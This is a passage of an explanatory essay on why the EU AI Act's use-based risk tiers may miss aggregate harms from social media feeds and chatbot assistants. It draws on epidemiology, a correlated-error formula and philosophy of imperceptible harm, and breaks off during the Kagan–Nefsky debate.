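# Why risk tiers based on single uses miss harms that arise across millions of users

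## How risk tiers classify AI systems

Many AI laws sort systems into risk tiers, which set a company's legal obligations according to how dangerous its system's intended use is. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act imposes heavy duties for software that ranks job applicants and almost none for spam filters. Critics object that this method misses aggregate harm, meaning serious harm to a population that consists of, or results from, effects that are mostly minor for each person. For example, if a social media feed made each of a hundred million readers very slightly more hostile to the other political side, the harm to any one reader would be small, but the country might still be worse off.

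The dispute centres on two kinds of system, recommender systems and general-purpose assistants. A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, as in a social media feed. Large feeds typically use engagement ranking, in which a model estimates how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching each candidate post, and the feed puts the posts with the best scores at the top. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model and used for many kinds of task, from homework to tax questions. Both kinds of system reach very large numbers of people, and neither has one narrow use for a regulator to classify.

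### Tiers, definitions and dates

The AI Act has four tiers. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, among them social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but only with risk management, data governance, logging, technical documentation and human oversight in place. This second tier covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys or medical devices (Article 6(1)), and stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring (Article 6(2)). Article 50 imposes transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content. Companies have no specific duties for systems outside all these provisions, though every company that provides or deploys AI must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The tiers can overlap, so the provider of a high-risk chatbot must also give users the disclosures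 in Article 50.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition has no separate term for the number of people exposed, so it can be applied either to each user or to all users together. If a system seriously harms one user in a million, the probability is tiny for any one user, but a hundred million users would suffer about a hundred cases. A public health agency would normally count the cases across all users. Legislators drew up lists of uses in advance instead of asking regulators to work out the risk of each system afresh.

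Those lists depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends for it. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Regulators find the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Damage to public debate counts only if someone can frame it as a breach of fundamental-rights law. Providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents (as must developers of the most capable models, under separate rules), so a feed outside the high-risk tier produces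 no such reports.

Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that should supervise and certify high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in products.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
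| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

In December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk duties yet. Even after the start dates, the duties won't apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before then until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

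### Where a social media feed lands

The highest risk tier in the EU AI Act consists of prohibited practices. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, where these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, under the same harm condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says both bans aim to keep individuals able to make autonomous decisions.

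An ordinary feed probably falls under neither. Engagement ranking changes what people see and so, to some degree, what they do, but a regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, behaviour that it distorted and a significant harm that followed. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, a provider need not intend to cause the harm, but common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

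The boundary between prohibited and lawful recommender systems is not sharp. Nannini's *From Categorical to Contextual* (2025), a legal analysis of recommender systems under the Act, relays one reading of the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions. Under that reading, the bans could cover opaque recommender systems, while personalised recommendations with transparent algorithms and user controls count as lawful persuasion. A feed that serves ever more extreme dieting videos to a teenager who lingers on them is a likelier target of the bans, because the user's age and the harm are both easy to identify. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), calls this pattern "SkinnyTok". It is a case of accumulation in one user, where harm builds up over repeated use and can be grave without adding up across people.

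A feed is not a safety component of a product, so Article 6(1) does not apply and the next test is Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count, and the list is exhaustive under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which went out for consultation in May 2026. News, entertainment and public conversation are not on the list. The nearest entry is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote.

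The Commission reads point 8(b) as covering systems whose providers intend them to influence how individuals vote or whether they vote at all, even if nobody aims to change the overall result. It calls a system's actual effect on votes after release "immaterial", so a chatbot built to influence voters in a campaign is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. A feed that tipped an election by accident would not be high-risk, because its provider did not intend to influence votes.

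The draft's examples show that similar systems can be classified differently. A recommender system that optimises the targeting and delivery of political advertising is high-risk. A recommender system that orders all the other posts on the same platform, including political ones, has a different purpose, and no entry covers it. Their classification would be the same even if the two systems shared most of their code and users spent far more time with the second.

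Article 6(3) provides an exemption from the high-risk tier. A provider may declare that a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without displacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as interests, reliability or behaviour. A personalised feed profiles its users every time it predicts what they will like, but this does not make an ordinary feed high-risk, because the profiling rule applies only to systems with an Annex III purpose and an ordinary feed does not have one.

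Nannini bases his criticism on this rule. His "profiling paradox" is that a helpful job or course recommender carries the same burden as a manipulative one, because both profile people. He also observes that the main risks of recommender systems come from collective effects, whereas the high-risk duties suit systems that decide individual cases. He proposes that courts interpret "significant risk" in Article 6(3) using four factors: how much a recommendation influences the final decision, how easily people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much control users keep. The size of the affected population could also count. News feeds are an edge case because a reader can easily undo one choice of article, but the cumulative effects on their worldview may last.

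The Commission's draft leaves little room for this. It makes the four statutory conditions the whole test, with no separate assessment of how much risk a system poses. Even a court that adopted Nannini's factors could apply them only to systems with an Annex III purpose, so it could remove a harmless course recommender from the high-risk tier but could not add a news feed. His complaint about burdens on useful systems and the critics' complaint about large feeds both arise because legislators classified kinds of use in advance and left nobody to measure the risk of a particular system.

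That leaves Article 50. A feed that only ranks other people's posts neither converses with users nor generates content, so it carries no transparency duty under these rules and ends in the lowest tier. (A tool on the same platform that generates images is a separate matter.)

A platform's reach can determine who supervises its AI systems, but it does not change their risk tier. Regulation 2026/1744 makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, for AI Act purposes, of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. The European Parliament and Council justified this by the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". They also directed the AI Office to start from the risk assessments that these platforms must carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

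### Where a general-purpose assistant lands

The same Article 5 tests apply to an assistant. A slight political slant in millions of its answers does not obviously involve a manipulative technique, and a regulator would struggle to identify anyone who had suffered significant harm from it.

The assistant falls outside Annex III because it is general-purpose. The European Commission's draft classes as high-risk a chatbot that political actors use to argue for a candidate or policy, and an application that asks voters about their views and names the closest party. A neutral chatbot that tells people on behalf of the election authorities when and where to vote is not high-risk. A general-purpose assistant can do all three jobs. Someone who asks it which party fits their opinions gets roughly what the voting application offers, but the developer did not present the assistant as a voting guide,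 and under the draft a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use.

A general-purpose assistant can enter the high-risk tier through its provider's marketing or through a business customer's changes. Promotional material counts as evidence of purpose, so a company that advertised its assistant for screening job applicants would probably bring it into the tier. Under Article 25, a firm that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

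The assistant falls under Article 50, which requires its provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Providers of assistants already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. Kommerskollegium objects that a label does not limit how far misleading material spreads. The objection is even stronger for private advice, where disclosure adds nothing because the user already knows the answer came from a chatbot. Developers of the most capable underlying models have further duties under the AI Act's rules on "systemic risk".

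So the assistant sits one tier above the feed because it converses and generates content, while the feed only selects it. Their tiers don't depend on which has the larger effect on society.

### How far the tiers depend on single uses

Per-use assessment means judging a system by what one kind of use can do to a person affected by it, without adding up effects across users. The high-risk tier works almost entirely this way. The European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. The provider must also classify the system before it goes on the market, when it has no users whose experiences could be added up. The draft does require providers to assess AI modules that work together as a whole, so that nobody can avoid the tier by splitting a system into harmless parts. But the test for the whole is whether it materially influences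 "an individual decision", which leaves out effects that add up across people.

Other parts of the Act do take scale into account. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, and the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*, a law firm's copy of the provision, include how widely people use a system or are likely to use it. The criteria also cover the potential extent of the harm, including its ability to affect multiple persons, and the benefits for individuals, groups and society at large.

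They only help the Commission decide whether a new use poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. The risk must concern health and safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be intended for one of the eight existing areas. Large feeds would have to be added under "democratic processes", which is half of the eighth area, and the case would again depend on what the provider intends. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to list the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final Act left them out. Once the Commission had added a use, a system would be high-risk whether it had ten users or ten million. According to the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the provision does not apply until December 2027.

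Recital 29 goes further, extending the reasoning behind the manipulation bans to significant harm to "groups of persons, including harms that may be accumulated over time". A regulator can therefore count harm that builds up over a year of exposure and need not find all of it in one session. But accumulation over time is different from accumulation across people, and the phrase most naturally fits the teenager with the dieting videos. Read together with "groups of persons", it might cover a harm that many users share, though the other conditions would still apply, above all the manipulative or exploitative practice. The recital singles out harms to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and political polarisation is not close to any of these. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted without creating duties of their own.

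The bans that legislators added in 2026 are better evidence that the Act can classify a system by more than its stated purpose. A provider may not market a system that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the safeguards are inadequate. A general image generator can therefore fall into the top tier, whatever its developer advertises it for. Legislators included abuse "at scale" among their reasons, but each such image can severely harm an identifiable victim. The bans are therefore a precedent for classifying a system by its foreseeable effects, but not for classifying one by a great many minor effects.

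The Act's definition of a widespread infringement also covers harm to "the collective interests of individuals", but only when an act or omission breaks EU law. The harms that worry the critics come mostly from lawful products. The usual criticism is therefore accurate only in the narrower sense that growth in users does not by itself move a feed or an assistant into a higher tier. The number of users can still influence which uses the Commission adds to the list and who supervises a platform.

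Laws elsewhere have a similar design. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, attaches duties to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, targets systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. In a comparison it presents as rough, Kommerskollegium finds other approaches in the United States and China. American states and private plaintiffs challenge addictive design in court after the fact. Chinese regulators intervene directly in how algorithms influence the public. The agency considers the system of state control behind these interventions incompatible with democratic values and due process.

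### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the criticism of risk tiers has four premises:

1. Risk tiers judge a system by its intended use and by what that use can do to a person affected by it.
2. Effects that are minor for each person can combine into serious harm to a population.
3. Social media feeds or general-purpose assistants do produce such harm.
4. No other legal duty catches it.

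The wording of the Act can settle only the first claim, which largely holds for the high-risk tier but less firmly for the prohibitions. A tier system that ignores combined effects does no damage if the combined effects of feeds and assistants turn out to be harmless, or if another statute covers them.

Kommerskollegium published its version of the argument in April 2026. The agency works on trade and the EU's internal market, so its author, Heidi Lund, worries about distorted competition and dependence on foreign AI as well as about citizens. She describes "cumulative collective societal risks", which arise when design features that are individually minor, lawful or commercially rational operate across millions of users over long periods and shift what a population sees, prefers and does. She divides them into informational risks, which concern the quality and control of circulating information;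 cognitive risks, which concern how people interpret it; and behavioural risks, such as design that fosters dependence.

Her diagnosis matches the first premise. EU product and digital law is designed to address identifiable harm to an individual, defects or illegal content, but the risks she describes can arise without any of these. "A single recommendation is not harmful", she writes, but a million of them, optimised toward the same behavioural outcome and running continuously across a population, may be. Market surveillance authorities oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, but no authority has a clear mandate over long-term effects on society. She finds a precedent in chemicals law, where the EU first regulated isolated hazards of specific substances, then moved to a broader system, REACH, because people are exposed to many chemicals at once.

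Lund also distinguishes feeds from language models. A feed may fragment what people see, whereas a language model that gives everyone broadly similar answers may present contested knowledge as settled to a whole population. The distinction is useful, but she overstates it when she writes that such models do not personalise their outputs, since assistants can now draw on a user's earlier conversations.

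The analysis is less secure on the third premise. Lund holds that the effects exist and that the remaining question is whether they are large and persistent enough to warrant regulation. She relies on large Facebook experiments that found measurable effects on voting and on users' emotional states. Those experiments show that a platform can shift behaviour by changing what it displays, but they do not measure how a feed's everyday operation affects a society. Lund concedes in her footnotes that scholars still dispute the size of filter bubbles and that systematic measurement of effects on trade remains limited.

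Lund uses a weaker form of the fourth premise. She accepts that the Digital Services Act already names risks to civic discourse and elections, but objects that the duty is hard to enforce. She proposes no new legislation and asks mainly for fuller use of the existing rules.

Lund argues least for the second premise, writing as though repetition and scale were enough to turn minor influence into structural change. Lund does not separate the ways this might happen. Small effects might add up, they might spread from one user to people who never saw the content, or millions of people might act on the same mistake in the same week. Each of these needs its own evidence, and an experiment that could detect one might miss another.

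## Five ways small effects add up to a large harm

The second premise is that effects that are minor for each person can combine into serious harm to a population. This claim is partly moral, because it depends on whether effects too small to notice should count at all. The rest is factual, and researchers in fields such as public health and economics faced the same problem long before AI.

Aggregate harm can be a total of small losses, such as wasted time, or a separate event that small effects bring about, such as a different election result. The effects need only be mostly minor, so the definition includes a system that barely affects nearly all its users and badly injures a few. It excludes a biased hiring tool that rejects a hundred thousand qualified applicants. The total damage is enormous, but each applicant's loss is serious enough for someone assessing a single use to notice.

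### How aggregate harm differs from related ideas

In *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis of harm from AI, Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to one identifiable person's interests, such as when a biased facial recognition system misidentifies someone. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, here the people of colour whom the system scans. Societal harm affects an interest "over and above the sum of individual interests". Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

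Aggregate harm overlaps with two of these categories. Wasted time added up across users resembles Smuha's collective harm, but each person's loss is trivial, whereas each act of discrimination is serious. A tipped election would be a societal harm. Smuha also requires the setback to be wrongful, and the effects of a lawful feed may not be. Her most useful point here is what she calls the threshold problem. People rarely challenge a practice when their loss is small compared with the cost of challenging it, so regulators and courts may hear no complaints about a harm that is large in total.

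Small effects can also accumulate within one person, however many others use the same app. Two minutes a day comes to about twelve hours a year. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that tests of single sessions miss this kind of harm. Families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of mounting reliance, lost sleep and social withdrawal, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. A regulator could find such harm by following a few hundred users for a year, without adding up effects across people. Effects can also accumulate within and across people at the same time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls for research on both individual and societal outcomes of daily AI use. It proposes investigating repeated reassurance and selective exposure as mechanisms, without assuming that they do harm.

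Aggregate harm is also narrower than structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use a structural perspective for cases in which a technology changes people's environment and incentives, so that harm follows even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. They give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules may have pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. In such cases, changing one agent's behaviour barely changes the risk. That is true of any single user of a feed, but may not be true of the platform, which can alter what a hundred million people see by changing one ranking model. The problem becomes structural if a platform that gave up engagement ranking would lose its users to a rival that kept it.

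Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "accumulative" for a far more drastic hypothesis, that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Aggregate harm involves no collapse, and its components are smaller. The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes, such as cyberattacks or propaganda that undermines public trust, are already serious where they occur.

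### Plain sum

Small losses can simply add up. Suppose a feed wastes two minutes a day for each of 100 million people. Together they lose 200 million minutes, or about 380 person-years, every day. Someone assessing a single use would see only two minutes, which any user could save by closing the app, and would miss the total.

The sum is valid only if the effects mostly run in the same direction. If half the users waste two minutes and the other half spend two minutes on something they are glad to have seen, the total may be close to zero. An average can also hide how the losses are distributed. The same 200 million minutes could come from one million people who each lose more than three hours a day while everyone else loses nothing. That would be a serious harm to heavy users, and a per-use assessor who examined heavy use could find it.

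No one person experiences 380 lost years, and philosophers disagree about whether such a total is as bad as the same amount of time taken from a few people. But once someone has measured the effect on each person, a plain sum is the easiest of the five forms to establish factually, because it requires no interaction between users and no threshold.

### Tipping point

Some outcomes change only when a total passes a threshold. In a hypothetical election with ten million voters, candidate A would beat candidate B by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000. If a feed leads 0.2% of all voters (20,000 people) to switch from A to B, B wins by the same margin instead. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points. If only 10,000 people had switched, the candidates would have tied.

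An assessor who studied this feed one user at a time would see that it did not change the votes of 499 people in 500, and would struggle to identify the one it swayed. The assessor would also miss the closeness of the race, which is not a property of the feed. The same software could decide a close election but would do no harm in one won by five points. Nobody classifying the system before its release could know how close the elections would be. A feed that moved equal numbers of voters in each direction would leave the margin unchanged, because only the net movement matters.

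The economist Alfred Kahn described a slower process of this sort in 1966 and named it the tyranny of small decisions. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed in 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. No single trip endangered the line. Together, the trips people took by other means left the railway without enough revenue, and the company had to decide whether to keep the service. The travellers were dismayed when it closed. Kahn argued that when a hundred consumers each choose an option, they have not necessarily voted for the combined result. In his view, consumers can lose out because they face only narrow choices and never get to decide the larger question.

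*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) extended the idea to ecology. Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 because landowners and developers converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time. Nobody planned the total loss, and no higher authority considered it as a whole. Odum describes the Florida Everglades as declining in the same way, as drainage canals, roads and wells were added one by one. Assessing risk one use at a time is like approving each canal on its own merits.

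Kahn's argument weakens a common defence of engagement ranking, that users get what they choose to click on. Users can make every click freely and still end up with a feed that most of them would reject if asked directly. Whether they would reject it is an empirical question, so anyone who applies the argument to feeds should ask them. Kahn relied on introspection when he judged that residents would have pledged more each year to keep their trains than they spent on tickets, and Odum wrote only that the public would "probably" have supported preserving the marshes.

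*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) extends the same idea into a general criticism of risk tiers. Paz argues that the tiers are based on the assumption that effects are roughly proportional to causes, while in a complex system a small change can have very large consequences. The paper offers no data, and its reasoning also allows for the opposite result, since Paz holds that feedback can dampen a change. A population may therefore absorb many small changes with little effect.

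### Rare severe cases

A system can be harmless to almost everyone and still injure many people. For example, if an assistant contributed to a severe outcome, such as a psychotic episode, in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would contribute to 10,000 such outcomes across a billion conversations.

An assessor who judges each use separately would see a failure rate of 0.001%, if the tests revealed any failures. A batch of 10,000 test conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a severe case, and finding one with 95% probability would take about 300,000. Even then, the assessor might reasonably call a rate of one in 100,000 very safe, and would miss the 10,000 cases because their number depends on how many conversations people hold. Counting conversations is also a simplification, since some harm builds up over weeks and one person may account for several of the severe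 cases. Some of those people would have become ill without the assistant, so the harm the assistant causes is the excess over the usual rate.

This form has the clearest precedent. In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 cases per thousand births, but accounted for 51% of cases because they had so many of the babies. Mothers aged 40 or over had a risk roughly 20 to 50 times as high but accounted for 13% of cases. A screening programme that tested only the older mothers would have missed most cases.

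Rose called one consequence the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. He estimated that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure, although most of those people would have stayed well for years anyway. More recently, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population-based sample for 29 years and found a similar pattern. Most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop dementia in that time.

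The paradox also helps explain why legislators might prefer to regulate by individual use. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, because a programme that protects identifiable people at high risk is intuitively attractive, while one that requires a great deal from everyone to prevent a few cases seems unrewarding. A law that singles out hiring tools and credit scoring has the same appeal. The people it protects can see what they gain, whereas each user would barely notice the benefit of a slightly less addictive feed.

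Rose also wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Because everyone would have the same exposure, they would find only differences in susceptibility. To discover the effect of smoking, they would have to compare whole populations, or one population at different times. When nearly everyone in a country uses similar feeds, comparing users with each other may likewise show who is vulnerable but not what the feeds do to all of them.

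But Rose's reasoning does not always favour broad measures. As *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes, protecting a high-risk group can be more efficient if many of the cases arise within it. If most severe outcomes from assistants occurred among people with a history of psychosis, for example, safeguards for those users could achieve more than small changes for everybody. Rose could also count heart attacks, because each is a definite event that happens to one person and doctors record it. Polarisation has no comparable cases to count, so his arithmetic transfers more easily to rare crises among users of assistants than to a general change in political mood.

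### Spillover

Spillover is the effect of one person's exposure on people who were not exposed. Someone who reads hostile posts all evening may be ruder about the other political party at work the next day, in front of colleagues who have never opened the app.

When a product's effects spread from users to non-users, the total harm grows, but comparing the two groups understates it. Suppose half a population uses a feed that raises each user's affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, by one point on a 100-point scale. Suppose also that conversation with users raises the gap by half a point for each non-user. The population's average then rises by 0.75 points. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of only half a point. If the researcher then assumed that non-users were unaffected, the estimate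 for the whole population would be 0.25 points, a third of the true figure.

Per-use assessment can protect some people who do not use the system. The AI Act's high-risk tier exists largely to protect people such as job applicants, who do not operate the software that ranks them. But an applicant is an identifiable person about whom the system produces a result, while the reader's colleague appears nowhere in the feed's data. An assessor would see the feed's effect on the reader and miss its effect on the people around the reader.

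Smuha adds that consent cannot solve this problem. A user may agree to let a company profile them and target political messages at them, but that doesn't protect other citizens, who also have to live with the election result. She compares this with pollution: a resident of one city may not mind a factory's emissions, but they still affect people in another city and future generations. How well the comparison holds depends on how much of the effect is passed on. Unlike smoke, hostility doesn't spread automatically, because a listener can disagree with an angry colleague or change the subject. Spillover could even reduce the harm if readers' hostility put others off.

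### Shared error

Shared error is a mistake or slant that many users receive because they consult the same model. It does not cancel in the average the way most mistakes from separate advisers do, where some err in one direction and some in the other.

The size of the difference follows from a standard formula. Let *n* be the number of users, and let *s* be the spread (the standard deviation) of the error in the advice that one of them receives. Errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two users, which is 0 if their advisers are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, each equal to *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*². So:

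Variance of the average error = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

In the final bracket, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks as the number of users grows, but *r* stays the same. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that, for panels of judges, the bracket can never fall below *r*, however many judges an organiser adds. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives the same result for groups of AI agents and shows that the pairs need not all be equally correlated, because *r* can stand for their average correlation.

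Suppose a million people each ask an assistant how much of their savings to put into a certain kind of investment, and the typical error is €1,000. If they had independent advisers, the average error would typically be €1 per person, or €1 million in total. If the correlation between any two people's errors were only 0.01, it would be about €100 per person, or €100 million in total.

| Correlation between users' errors (*r*) | Typical error in the average of a million users | Number of independent advisers that would give the same average error |
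|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | €10 | 9,901 |
| 0.01 | €100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | €316 | 10 |
| 1 | €1,000 | 1 |

A per-use assessor would see a typical error of €1,000 in every row but miss the correlation between users, because no test of one person's advice can reveal it. Even someone who compared a handful of answers would find a correlation of 0.01 hard to notice, yet at that level a million people's errors cancel no better than those of a hundred independent people. A fixed slant is worse, because it does not average out to zero over many questions as the formula assumes. If the model always recommends €50 too much, that €50 stays in the average whatever the value of *r*.

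Users cannot count on avoiding the problem by choosing different assistants. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found that the errors of different language models are also correlated, and more strongly among more capable models.

However, correlation does not increase the number of mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a version of the formula for answers that are either right or wrong. If advisers are right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, about 10% of users get a wrong answer to each question, and a majority of a million users is almost never wrong. If the advisers all rely on one model that is equally accurate and gives everyone the same answer, all the users are wrong together on one question in ten. Over many questions, the average user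 receives the same number of wrong answers in both cases. Correlation therefore makes little difference to the total harm in private matters, such as how long to boil an egg, but it matters when the outcome depends on what people do together, as in a referendum, a bank run or a rush to buy the same shares.

The comparison with independent advisers also overstates how accurate the average was before assistants, because people who read the same newspaper or consulted the same encyclopedia already shared some errors. If the correlation was 0.005 before assistants and rose to 0.01, the typical error in the average would grow by about 40%, not a hundredfold. If the assistant also halved the error in each person's advice, the typical error in the average would be about 30% smaller than before. To find out which of these had happened, a regulator would have to compare many users' errors on the same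 questions before and after they began to rely on assistants.

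## Whether effects too small to notice count when added together

Small losses add up to something serious only if each one counts for something. A regulator who thought unnoticed effects had no moral importance could accept every calculation about wasted minutes and still conclude that nothing bad had happened. Philosophers have argued about such effects since the 1970s, usually with invented cases in which each act seems harmless but the outcome is plainly bad.

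### Beans and switches

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits return a week later with some qualms. They notice that each of the hundred plates holds a hundred baked beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from each plate. Nobody can detect the pleasure of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Glover puts it in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before.

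Glover concluded that the harm of each theft is a fraction of the noticeable harm, not zero. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on his paper, a bandit who takes one bean from everybody has still taken the equivalent of one lunch. Glover applied this "principle of divisibility" to cases such as pollution, where every act adds a little to the outcome. He treated elections differently because their result changes at one particular vote.

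Another British philosopher, Parfit (1984), gives a harsher case in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each used to have one victim and turn a switch on him a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

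Parfit gave two explanations of why these "Harmless Torturers" act wrongly. The first is that pain might get worse by an amount the sufferer cannot notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a great deal of suffering, spread over a thousand people. Many readers reject the idea of unnoticed pain, so Parfit also argued, without relying on it, that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". For example, suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong.

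In The New York Times, Paul Bloom and Matthew Jordan applied the thought experiment about harmless torturers to online shaming. They described a woman who lost her job and went into hiding after her ironic tweet about white privilege drew tens of thousands of angry tweets. Most people who join in such attacks make no threats and only like or retweet.

The principle about sets has a gap, however. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in the set. If a torturer's button makes no difference to the pain, he can say that his act is not among those that cause it. Parfit had tried to define membership, but he later admitted that his definitions excluded the acts he wanted to condemn. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he withdrew the appeal to sets altogether ("the mistake was mine") and relied on the total effect of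 each single act.

The change matters less for a platform than for its users. One company decides how to rank posts for all its users, so its choice is a single act with a very large total effect. Nefsky's question would be pressing if several companies each added an unnoticeable amount to the same person's distress, because each could then deny that its product had made any difference.

### Whether some act always makes a difference

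The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the puzzle rests on a factual mistake. His paper *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Twenty-four of every 25 purchases change nothing, and the remaining one causes a farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who does not know where she falls in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

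Kagan argues that the torturers' case must work in a similar way. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. With no switches on, he says he is not in pain. If no single switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with all thousand on, he is in agony and says so. At least one switch must therefore have changed how he felt, perhaps only enough to make him hesitate before answering. Anyone who flips a switch runs some risk of flipping one that changes how he feels.

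Nefsky replied the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that the victim's answer might change without any change in how he feels. "In pain" is vague, like "bald" and "heap", the stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). A single grain never seems to turn a pile into a heap, but someone asked after each added grain whether the pile is a heap will at some point switch to "yes". The switch may only show how that person uses a vague word.

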